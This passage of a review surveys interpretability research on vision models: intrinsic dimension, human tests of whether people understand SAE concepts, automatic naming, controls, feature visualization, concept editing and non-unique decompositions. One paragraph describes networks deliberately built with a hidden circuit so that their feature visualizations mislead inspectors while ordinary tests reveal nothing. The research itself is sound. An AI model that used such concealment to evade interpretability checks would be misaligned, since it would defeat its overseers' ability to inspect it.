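Dimension can also describe the data instead of the activations. Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, study how closely a model's possible outputs cover the true range of the data. The representation gap is the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest point the model can produce. For n training examples, they prove that it approaches

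J / n^(2/d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the task and J is a constant that depends on the shape of the data.

The main proof concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Without built-in symmetries, a diffusion model that minimises its training loss perfectly can produce only its training examples. The gap is then the squared distance from a typical data point to the nearest training example. If n examples cover a d-dimensional surface, neighbouring examples are roughly n^(−1/d) apart, and squaring this distance gives the formula n^(−2/d).

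An equivariant model has an architecture that respects a symmetry. For instance, rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Such a model can produce all the rotated copies of its training examples, so it needs examples only for the variation that rotation does not cover. The surface of a sphere has two dimensions, but building in rotation about one axis leaves only one. With 100 times as much data, the gap shrinks by a factor of 100 without the symmetry and 10,000 with it. In a task with 20 dimensions, it would shrink by a factor of only 1.6.

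This explains why low intrinsic dimension and the right symmetries can reduce the need for data. Perera and colleagues extend the result to supervised prediction and confirm the predicted rates on artificial data. The theory does not directly cover DINOv2, because the theorem requires an exact symmetry built into the architecture, while DINOv2's training only encourages similar outputs for different crops of an image.

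### Whose dimension, and for which task

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different clouds and different outcomes:

| Study | Whose dimension | Which is better | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | each class | low | separating many classes with arbitrary labels |
| Sorscher and colleagues | each class | high | learning a class from few examples |
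| Chou and colleagues | each familiar class | high, at similar accuracy | learning classes from other collections |
| Yadav | all images together | high | accuracy on ImageNet |
| Perera and colleagues | the data, after removing symmetries | low | covering the data with few examples |

A representation can easily have low dimension within each class and high dimension overall. If 1,000 classes each shrank to a single point, every class would have a dimension of zero, but the points together could span 999 dimensions. A single concept or task can also need only a few dimensions of a large representation. One example is the eight-dimensional readout of geometric information from DINOv2 described earlier, although *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* reports that this readout fell behind the full probe around layer 12.

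The results on capacity and few-shot learning both concern the dimension of individual classes, so their apparent conflict comes from the difference in task. ResNet50's classes have a dimension of about 35 in a layer with 2,048 coordinates. If the classes extended without limit, that layer would have room for only about 58 of them under arbitrary labels. A prototype learner that compares two classes is far below this limit. Its main problem is estimating the class centres accurately from a few examples, and extra dimensions reduce the effect of errors in those estimates. When the layer must separate many classes and examples are plentiful, the extra dimensions are a disadvantage.

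### Studies that change the geometry

Chou and colleagues report correlations and leave interventions to future work. A training recipe could lower class dimension and harm transfer through separate mechanisms, and then restoring the dimension would not improve transfer. The measures might still help in choosing between models, as long as the same correlations hold for new models.

Cohen and colleagues changed the geometry directly by editing AlexNet's activations. Enlarging the clouds reduced capacity, and randomising the positions of their centres increased it. Replacing each cloud with a ball of the same effective radius and dimension left capacity almost unchanged. When the balls instead kept the radius measured at the pixels but had each layer's actual dimension, they reached between 55% and 90% of the full capacity, so the fall in dimension mattered more than the fall in radius. Sorscher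 and colleagues varied each term of their formula in artificial clouds and found the errors it predicted. These experiments show that geometry determines how separable given clouds are, but not that training a network to have a different geometry would make it generalise better.

Yadav makes a broader causal claim, based on two changes to the last layer's activations. Adding noise to the activations of three networks raised their dimension and lowered the networks' accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the change in dimension and the change in accuracy. But noise also pushes activations across class boundaries, which would lower accuracy regardless of the dimension. Accuracy fell by 75.7 percentage points in DenseNet121 but by only 1.5 points in ResNet18, where the dimension rose from 9.8 to about 229.

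The other change removed minor directions with principal component analysis, which lowered the dimension and left accuracy almost the same (an average loss of 0.03 points). If lower dimension caused better accuracy, accuracy should have risen. The noise result also conflicts with the comparison across models, where higher dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy. The experiments show that noise is harmful and that many directions are unnecessary for CIFAR-10, but not that dimension itself controls accuracy.

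The LeJEPA experiments described earlier compared regularisers during training. This is closer to the intervention needed, but the experiments changed the overall distribution of embeddings, not the dimension of each class. A more direct test would train one architecture with different penalties on class dimension, select versions with equal accuracy on familiar classes, and compare how well they learn new ones.

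## Whether people can understand the concepts

A concept can be real in a model even if people cannot understand it. It is real if the model's activations contain it and the model's outputs depend on it, which researchers can check by removing the concept. A person understands it if they can say what it responds to, or predict how it will respond to a new image. For example, people could not interpret most of the least universal dimensions that Mahner, Lam and colleagues found in 162 vision models, although these dimensions were about as important as the others for reproducing a network's similarities. People can also give a concept a convincing name when it actually responds to something else. Looking through the images that activate an atom most strongly cannot rule out either problem, so researchers have borrowed methods from psychophysics, which measures how people respond to controlled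 stimuli.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced a forced-choice test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In its standard form, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit (a neuron or channel) most strongly and nine that activate it least, then decides which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing is right half the time. For InceptionV1, participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images, which a program optimises to activate the unit as much as possible. With only one strongly activating image for reference, they were right 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. People who knew the technology did no better than those who didn't.

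*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and larger models or training sets did not raise it. That figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet. When the new photographs were slightly less extreme, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

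Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can also pass the test without understanding the unit. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, participants can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

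Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the ranking. The reversal depends on using subtraction, though, because ResNet-50's higher baseline leaves room for a gain of only 40 points, compared with 46.4 for the transformer. Participants achieved 57.5% of the possible gain for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, which is practically a tie. Either way, the raw scores are a poor basis for ranking models.

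### Pointing to a concept and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They compared six vision transformers, two trained on labels (Small and Base) and the Base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They trained a TopK SAE on patch tokens from one late layer of each model, so participants judged atoms instead of neurons. To choose comparable atoms, they used one photograph from each of 559 categories and, for each photograph, picked the three atoms that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different atoms per model. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

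For each atom, participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, a heatmap for each, and a synthetic image. In the click task, they then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the atom to respond. The score compares the clicked pixel with that photograph's own heatmap. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ is the share with a value below the heatmap's mean, the score is

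s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p is less than p_μ, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

Suppose 70% of pixels are below the mean. A click on a pixel that exceeds 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75, and a click on one that exceeds 35% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5, the score for a pixel of average value, as chance. This is only approximately right, since random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.40.

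In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the atom and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. "Plausibility" is the average CLIP similarity between the description and the most important regions of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and images average 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same atom. The table gives the scores for the Base models, with click scores (localizability) multiplied by 100.

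| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised model scored highest on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's atoms, although they located them least accurately and agreed least about what they were. A researcher's confidence that they understand a DINOv2 concept is therefore weak evidence that they do, especially when its label depends on inspection alone, as with "motion blur" for a concept found only on registers.

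The size of the supervised model's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, its lead over the next Base model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, while DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest.

The original heatmaps came from RISE, the masking method. It highlights the rabbit even for an Elsewhere concept that is active only in the area around the rabbit. A participant could therefore score well by clicking on the rabbit, even if they mistook the concept for an ordinary rabbit detector.

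Colin and colleagues suggest that the large pretrained models may rely on features that are effective but hard for people to understand. Another possible explanation is the choice of atoms. All of them mattered for naming ImageNet objects, and a network trained on category labels is more likely to form atoms that match nameable objects. Someone who always clicked on the main object might then do well on the supervised model without understanding its atoms. Repeating the control with uninformative reference images on the click task would measure this effect.

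The scores also come from only one SAE design at one layer. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE with a different seed, 50% to 84% of the atoms recurred, depending on the model. Counting only those atoms changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points, so unstable atoms do not explain the gap. The choice of dictionary still might, since a different kind could divide the same activations into concepts that people find easier or harder to grasp.

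### Accuracy, locality and human similarity

Colin and colleagues compared the three scores with other properties of the six models to find out what makes a model's atoms understandable. Locality is the Hoyer score of the heatmaps, which is higher when the response is concentrated in fewer pixels. Coarse similarity measures how well a model predicts which of three different objects people consider the odd one out, using photographs from the THINGS collection. Fine similarity concerns smaller visual differences. The table shows the correlations.

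| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| ADE20k segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse human similarity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine human similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

None of the correlations with accuracy or segmentation is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six data points must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. All six values in the first two rows are negative, so the results are compatible with a moderate trade-off as well as with no relation.

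The positive findings have the same weakness. Colin and colleagues tested 33 correlations, between 11 properties and three scores. After a standard correction for that many tests, only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant. They describe these figures as rank correlations, but a rank correlation across six models without ties cannot be 0.91 or 0.99. The figures are probably ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can dominate.

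Locality is still a plausible cause. People can readily name a response confined to a beak, but when a response covers half the picture they have to guess what its parts have in common. However, the same heatmaps determine both the locality measure and the click score, which could inflate the correlation between them. Locality's correlation with agreement avoids this problem because agreement is scored without heatmaps, although at 0.82 it is barely significant.

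Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for such a link among individual neurons and found no reliable one. Their result may not carry over to SAE atoms, but it raises the possibility that locality merely accompanies some other difference between the six models. Comparing atoms within each model would help to separate these explanations and provide hundreds of data points per model. DINOv3, whose training protects local detail, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on the click task. This fits the locality explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

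### Where model and human similarities diverge

The odd-one-out task can also show how similarity in a model differs from similarity as people judge it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. They simulated the same task for VGG-16, an older image classifier, by treating the two images with the most similar activations as the matching pair. They extracted 68 dimensions that predict the human choices and 70 that predict the network's.

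Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "stringy", or mixed the two, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same visual bias. A direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones, even though many looked easy to interpret and heatmaps and generated images seemed to confirm their labels. A label can therefore fit an atom's top images even if people would apply that word to different images.

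In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements at three levels of abstraction, in a dataset called Levels, and fine-tuned several models to agree better with people. The table shows how often the models chose the same odd one out as most participants, and how often people agreed with each other. Guessing would give 33%.

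| Images in each set of three | Original models (%) | Fine-tuned models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original models were good at recognising class boundaries and much worse at broad relations between categories. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning, lizards were closer to other animals.

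The fine-tuning method, AligNet, starts with a large "teacher" model. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to the teacher's embeddings so that they predicted human choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were. If the similarities of the three possible pairs are S₁, S₂ and S₃, the probability that the first pair belongs together is

exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + exp(S₃)].

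Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The teacher then labelled ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs with probabilities like these, and the other models learned to reproduce the probabilities. Most sets contained two images from one cluster of the teacher's embeddings and one from another, which emphasises differences between groups.

Fine-tuning also improved generalisation. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at naming pet breeds. Every model improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points, and on benchmarks where the training and test images show different subgroups of the same category.

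Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the models and measured the effect, which is better evidence than a correlation across existing models. But the models also learned from a large teacher model, so some of the gain may come from what the teacher had learned before it was trained on human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgements contain errors and vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable.

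Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that coarse similarity makes atoms understandable. On the broad comparisons, the original label-trained ViT-B scored lowest of all the models (36.1%) and DINOv2 scored highest (57.4%). In Colin and colleagues' study, people understood ViT-B's atoms best, and DINOv2's were among the hardest to understand. Yet coarse similarity on the same Levels dataset correlated positively with the click score (0.71). The two teams may have used different versions of ViT-B or calculated similarity differently. Running the click and description tasks on models before and after AligNet fine-tuning would test the idea directly.

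### Naming concepts automatically

Testing a whole dictionary with people is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000, and a DINOv2 dictionary can have 32,000 atoms. Several recent projects therefore use other models to name concepts and check the names.

Some checks of concept names are easy to pass. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons in an image classifier, where a name counts as confirmed if at least 80% of images showing the concept activate the neuron. The neuron named "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of images showing that concept but also to 53% of other images. For *CFM* (2026), a method that extracts and names concepts, an AI judge checked whether the ten leading names for a photograph described something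 in it. The names were correct 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random, but a name can describe something in the photograph that doesn't activate the atom. Editing images to change only the named attribute, as Klotz and colleagues did, is a better way to test whether that attribute activates the atom.

A stricter test is whether someone who knows only the name can predict when the atom will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this test from research on language models. They cut each image into 16 squares and had a model write a caption for each one. A language model uses the captions and activation strengths for five images to propose what the atom responds to. It then uses that explanation to predict the activation of every square in ten more images from captions alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For DINOv2, the averages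 were 0.06–0.16 for TopK SAEs and 0.35–0.43 for matching-pursuit SAEs. In a control test, shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information, although they may leave out details that affect an atom's activation.

They compared this score with the performance of 16 people who did a similar task for two atoms. Across 14 images, the correlation between the human and automatic scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model did better than the average participant on both atoms. On the one that responds to branches, for instance, it scored 0.66 and the average participant scored 0.51. Two atoms are too few to show that the automatic score can replace human tests.

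In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) showed images directly to the language model GPT-4.1. The model named an atom from examples with high and low activation, then used the name to sort new images into those that activate the atom and those that don't. They scored the sorting with F1, where random answers get about 50%. They tested SAEs on DINOv3's class tokens for computer-generated faces and satellite images, and on a specialised model for tissue slides.

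Showing only the most activating images, the usual practice, worked badly on real photographs. For satellite images it scored 65.0%, compared with 71.2% for a random selection from the upper half of the activations. One tissue atom named for pale staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but do not show what the concept normally looks like. Generated pairs of images that differed only in the concept helped with faces, where glasses or a hat can be removed, but made names worse for satellite images and tissue. It is unclear, for example, what the counterpart of an image of open water would be.

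Meissen and colleagues also tested the method on facial attributes with known names, using linear probes instead of SAE atoms. The generated names scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. With examples chosen the same way, names for SAE atoms on the same faces scored only 65.9%. The method can therefore find a good name when one exists, and many of the atoms may have no short description. The comparison is somewhat uneven because people already had words for the attributes.

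## What an explanation of a vision model can establish

An atom can have an accurate name and still have no effect on the model's predictions, and another dictionary might not contain it at all. An explanation based on concepts can make four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The concepts rebuild the activations | low error on new images, and similar predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
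| A concept matches something in the world | labelled or edited images that played no part in finding the concept |
| The model uses the concept | a change in the output when researchers change the concept, compared with other edits of the same size |
| The decomposition is the only correct one | a proof or an exhaustive search that rules out the alternatives |

The claim about rebuilding is the easiest to check, but a dictionary can still lose information that matters to a task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's image embeddings with an SAE's reconstructions. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. The SAE was trained on Tiny ImageNet's training images, so unfamiliar pictures did not cause the drop.

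### Rediscovering known categories

You can test whether atoms match real categories by training an SAE without labels and checking whether it finds categories that people have already labelled. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on patch tokens from ImageNet and tested them on the 150 classes of ADE20K. For each class, they used training images to pick the atom that best predicted whether a patch belonged to the class.

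They then scored that atom on new images by its average precision, which is 1 if the atom ranks every patch of the class above all other patches. In the table, a class counts as found if the score is at least 0.3. Purity is the share of an atom's 16 most active patches that belong to the class.

| Method | R² | Purity (%) | Mean average precision | Classes found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.38 | 79.5 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
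| Principal component analysis | 0.65 | 61.2 | 0.09 | 7.9 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.54 | 74.8 | 0.31 | 41.7 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.30 | 80.8 | 0.32 | 45.0 |

A method that reconstructs activations well does not necessarily match categories well. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its first atoms have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves. It had the worst reconstruction in the table but found the most classes, while principal component analysis had the best reconstruction and found few.

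The purity scores show that a concept's top images are a poor guide to the whole concept. K-means had purer top patches than the ReLU SAE but found almost no classes, probably because each cluster covered only a small part of a class.

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, and even the best method missed more than half the classes. Results were better on a narrower set of images. A Matryoshka SAE trained on 56,300 pictures of fish found nine of ten labelled body parts, with a mean average precision of 0.61. Parts that covered fewer patches were harder to find, which matters because the long-term aim is to discover structures biologists have not named, and many of those may be rare.

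Failing to find a concept in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP atom that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 atom responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but DINOv2 could represent Brazil with several atoms, or in a way that the sparse autoencoder missed. A linear probe for Brazilian scenes would test the claim more directly.

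### Controls with untrained networks and shuffled labels

A method can also find convincing concepts in a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced two controls for heatmaps. One replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. A heatmap that explains what the network learned should change in both cases. Several popular methods produced nearly the same maps, partly because they mostly traced edges in the image, while others, including plain gradients, passed.

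*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this warning to probes, SAEs and causal methods. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. Even when there is no real effect, 600 tests at the 5% level give about 30 positive results.

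Even after correcting for the number of tests, a probe or SAE can find real patterns that training did not create. A network with random weights gives similar activations to similar patches, so its activations contain patterns that come from the images. For the object-position probes described earlier, only the comparison with an untrained network showed how much training had contributed.

To make this comparison formal, researchers can run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones. If r of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

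p = (r + 1)/(B + 1).

The right control depends on the claim. Random weights test whether training produced a pattern. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Shuffled labels test whether a probe could have fitted almost anything, and randomly rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons matter.

None of these controls shows that the model uses a pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

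### Whether synthetic images can be trusted

Feature visualization starts with noise or a photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to activate a unit more strongly. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that the resulting picture can be completely misleading. They built networks with a hidden circuit that detects whether an input looks like a photograph or a visualization in progress. A unit in such a network could respond to rabbits in photographs while its visualization showed something unrelated. The networks behaved normally on photographs, so ordinary tests would not reveal the circuit.

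Geirhos and colleagues also found that an unmodified InceptionV1, which has no circuits designed to deceive, processed visualizations very differently from photographs in most layers. A visualization can therefore activate a unit strongly through processing that photographs rarely trigger.

In the human tests described earlier, synthetic images helped people predict how InceptionV1's units would respond, but photographs helped more.

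Another reply is to keep the images closer to photographs. In their online viewer for DINOv2 concepts, Fel and colleagues start from photographs that already activate a concept and adjust them over 1,024 steps, keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail similar to that in natural images. This should reduce the problem, but we still need to check whether adding the same feature to an ordinary photograph activates the concept.

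### Editing a concept and observing the prediction

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can change its coefficient and observe the output. In their study of CLIP and DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues encode an activation x, change the coefficient of atom i from zᵢ to z′ᵢ, and decode the result. They then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything except the edit cancels, which leaves

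x′ = x + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the atom. Information that the dictionary fails to rebuild therefore stays in the activation.

In one example, CLIP identified a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing, found an atom that seemed to represent blue feathers and reduced its coefficient. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another, they suppressed a "sand" atom in every patch of a beach scene in DINOv2. A segmentation probe relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and the rest of the picture stayed almost the same.

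These results fit the proposed labels, and the new predictions are sensible, but they are individual examples without a success rate across many images. With a linear readout, suppressing any atom aligned with the "blue jay" weights would lower the blue jay score, whether the atom represented blue feathers, crest shape or blue jays as a whole. Editing other atoms on the same patches by the same amount would show how specific the effect is.

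### Steering CLIP without labels

Better accuracy after an edit doesn't necessarily show that the individual concepts matter. Chatzoudis and colleagues developed Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which multiplies all of an image's active SAE coefficients by a number γ greater than 1. It decodes the codes before and after this change, adds λ times the difference to the original embedding, and rescales the result to its original length. Before rescaling, the new embedding is

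x + α(x − b) + αe, with α = λ(γ − 1),

where b is the SAE's learned offset, which is close to the average embedding, and e is the reconstruction minus x. With x = (3, 2), b = (1, 1), α = 1 and no reconstruction error, the embedding moves to (5, 3), directly away from the average. This suppresses what images have in common and strengthens what is distinctive about this one.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for one version of CLIP. The last two methods use similar training images with their true labels to choose the direction of the edit.

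| Method | CIFAR-100 | Birds (CUB-200) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0 | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| VS2 | 68.1 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Labelled neighbours, without an SAE | 84.1 | 61.5 | 84.1 |
| Labelled neighbours, with an SAE | 85.4 | 61.9 | 81.6 |

VS2 improved accuracy on all three collections, but the formula shows that a perfect SAE would only move the embedding away from b. Subtracting the average embedding could do the same without extracting any concepts. The main comparisons do not include this simpler method, so they cannot show what the SAE contributes.

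Most of the large gain in the last row also comes from the labelled neighbours. Chatzoudis and colleagues take this gain as evidence that choosing the right atoms could help a great deal, since the atoms that matter most for reconstruction are often not the ones that matter for classification. But steering without an SAE produced gains of similar size, so the potential for improvement is not specific to sparse concepts.

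### Edits outside the model's normal range

An edit can create an activation that no photograph would produce. Suppose blue feathers and a crest always occur together, so that all activations, written as (blue, crest), lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Setting only the blue coordinate to zero for a bird at (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is off the line. One readout might detect blue jays from the blue coordinate and another from the crest coordinate. Their outputs would match on every photograph but be opposite after the edit. The experiment shows that the readouts differ, but not how either would behave on a real bird with a crest and no blue feathers. In a deeper network, later layers may respond to such an activation in ways that have little to do with the concept.

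Large edits increase the risk, and so do dictionaries trained on different images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues applied an SAE trained on three other collections to photographs of aircraft, steering lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. They then skipped steering whenever the SAE's reconstruction error was above a threshold. This left every aircraft photograph unsteered and restored the original accuracy. The check measures whether the original activation resembles those the SAE was trained on, so it could still miss an edit that turns a typical activation into an unusual one.

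A safer approach is to use values that occur in real images, as in the experiments on generating pretzels, and to measure how far the edited activation is from its nearest real neighbours. Even then, an edit that has no effect does not prove the concept is unused, because another part of the network may compensate for its removal.

### Sets of concepts that are sufficient for a prediction

When several concepts can each support a prediction, removing one at a time may make all of them look irrelevant. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other listed concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no concept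 can be dropped without losing that effect.

Suppose a model predicts "ship" if it detects a hull, or if it detects both water and a harbour. For an image with all three, the abductive explanations are {hull} and {water, harbour}, and the contrastive explanations are {hull, water} and {hull, harbour}. Erasing any one concept leaves the prediction unchanged. Each contrastive set shares a concept with every abductive set, because erasing its concepts must block every way of reaching the prediction. One of the paper's algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation.

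Checking whether three concepts out of 20 are sufficient for a prediction would normally require testing all 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations of the other 17. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they need only one test, with all 17 erased. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail if a concept counts against the class.

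In tests of CLIP and two older classifiers on everyday objects and satellite images, a few short explanations covered most of the images that received the same prediction, and they also applied to new images. The concept "harbour" was enough for the prediction in some photographs of ships, as was "forest" in some of deer. Such results can show that a model depends on backgrounds.

However, whether a concept is "sufficient" depends on the list of concepts. Erasing 20 concepts leaves most of an embedding's dimensions intact, so "harbour" may be sufficient only together with information about the hull that no listed concept captures. The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, and a learned linear map connects them to the other classifiers, so a vector labelled "harbour" might capture something else in those models. Erasure can also change concepts that it is meant to preserve.

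### One hexagon, two decompositions

Evidence that a model uses a set of concepts does not show that the set is the only correct one. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, activations are sums of points from convex regions. Fel and colleagues state as a theorem that even the complete set of possible activations generally does not determine those regions.

Their proof uses the reach of a region, h(u), which is the largest value of u · x for any point x in the region. When regions add, so do their reaches:

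h(u) = h₁(u) + h₂(u) + … + h_m(u).

Finding the regions means splitting one function into several, which can usually be done in more than one way. Each part must itself be the reach of a convex region, so the proof's claim that almost any split is valid is too strong. The amount of ambiguity depends on the shape. *More indecomposable polyhedra* (Przesławski and Yost, 2016) gives triangles as an example of shapes that cannot be divided into dissimilar parts.

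To illustrate the theorem, Fel and colleagues split one side of a rectangle into two shorter parallel segments. That ambiguity is mostly harmless, since joining the segments restores the original side. A regular hexagon has a more serious one. Take the three directions from the earlier superposition example:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87).

The points a, b and c sum to zero, and the six points a, −c, b, −a, c and −b are the corners of a regular hexagon. One way to build the hexagon is to add the three segments from zero to a, b and c. Each segment could represent a property that is present to some degree, such as "furry", "striped" or "in shadow".

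Another way is to add two triangles that point in opposite directions. The first has corners 0, −a and c, which could represent a rabbit, a fox and a cat. The second has corners 0, a and −c, which could represent the left, centre and right of the image. Adding one corner from each triangle gives the same six points and the centre:

| Activation | With three segments | With two triangles |
|---|---|---|
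| a | furry | rabbit, centre |
| −c | furry and striped | rabbit, right |
| b | striped | fox, right |
| −a | striped and in shadow | fox, left |
| c | in shadow | cat, left |
| −b | furry and in shadow | cat, centre |
| 0 | none, or all three | rabbit on the left, fox in the centre or cat on the right |

Both decompositions fill the hexagon, so both rebuild every activation without error. *An example of Mirror Symmetry for Fano threefolds* (2019) gives the same two decompositions for a slanted copy of the hexagon. Since triangles are indecomposable, we cannot turn one decomposition into the other by dividing its parts further. The first describes three properties that can combine freely, and the second describes two properties with three competing values each.

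How often each activation occurs could help us choose between the two accounts, but only with further assumptions. If each of the three properties is fully present half the time and absent otherwise, independently of the others, 25% of activations fall at the centre. If every animal is equally common, every position is equally common, and animal and position are independent, 33% do. Without independence, either account can produce any frequencies.

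### When a code is identifiable

Sparsity is one assumption that can make a code unique. Suppose two codes, each with at most k active atoms, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that sums to zero. The atom with the largest coefficient must be cancelled by at most 2k − 1 others, and each of these can cancel at most a fraction ε of it, where ε is the dictionary's coherence. This is impossible if

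(2k − 1)ε < 1,

so under that condition the code is unique.

For eight active atoms, the guarantee requires a coherence below 0.067. The nearly ideal dictionary that Fel and colleagues built for comparison meets this condition, with a coherence of 0.066. Their learned dictionary does not, because it contains pairs of opposite atoms. Many of its codes may still be unique, because the condition covers the worst case. But the result also assumes perfect reconstruction, and several codes may fit about equally well when some error is allowed.

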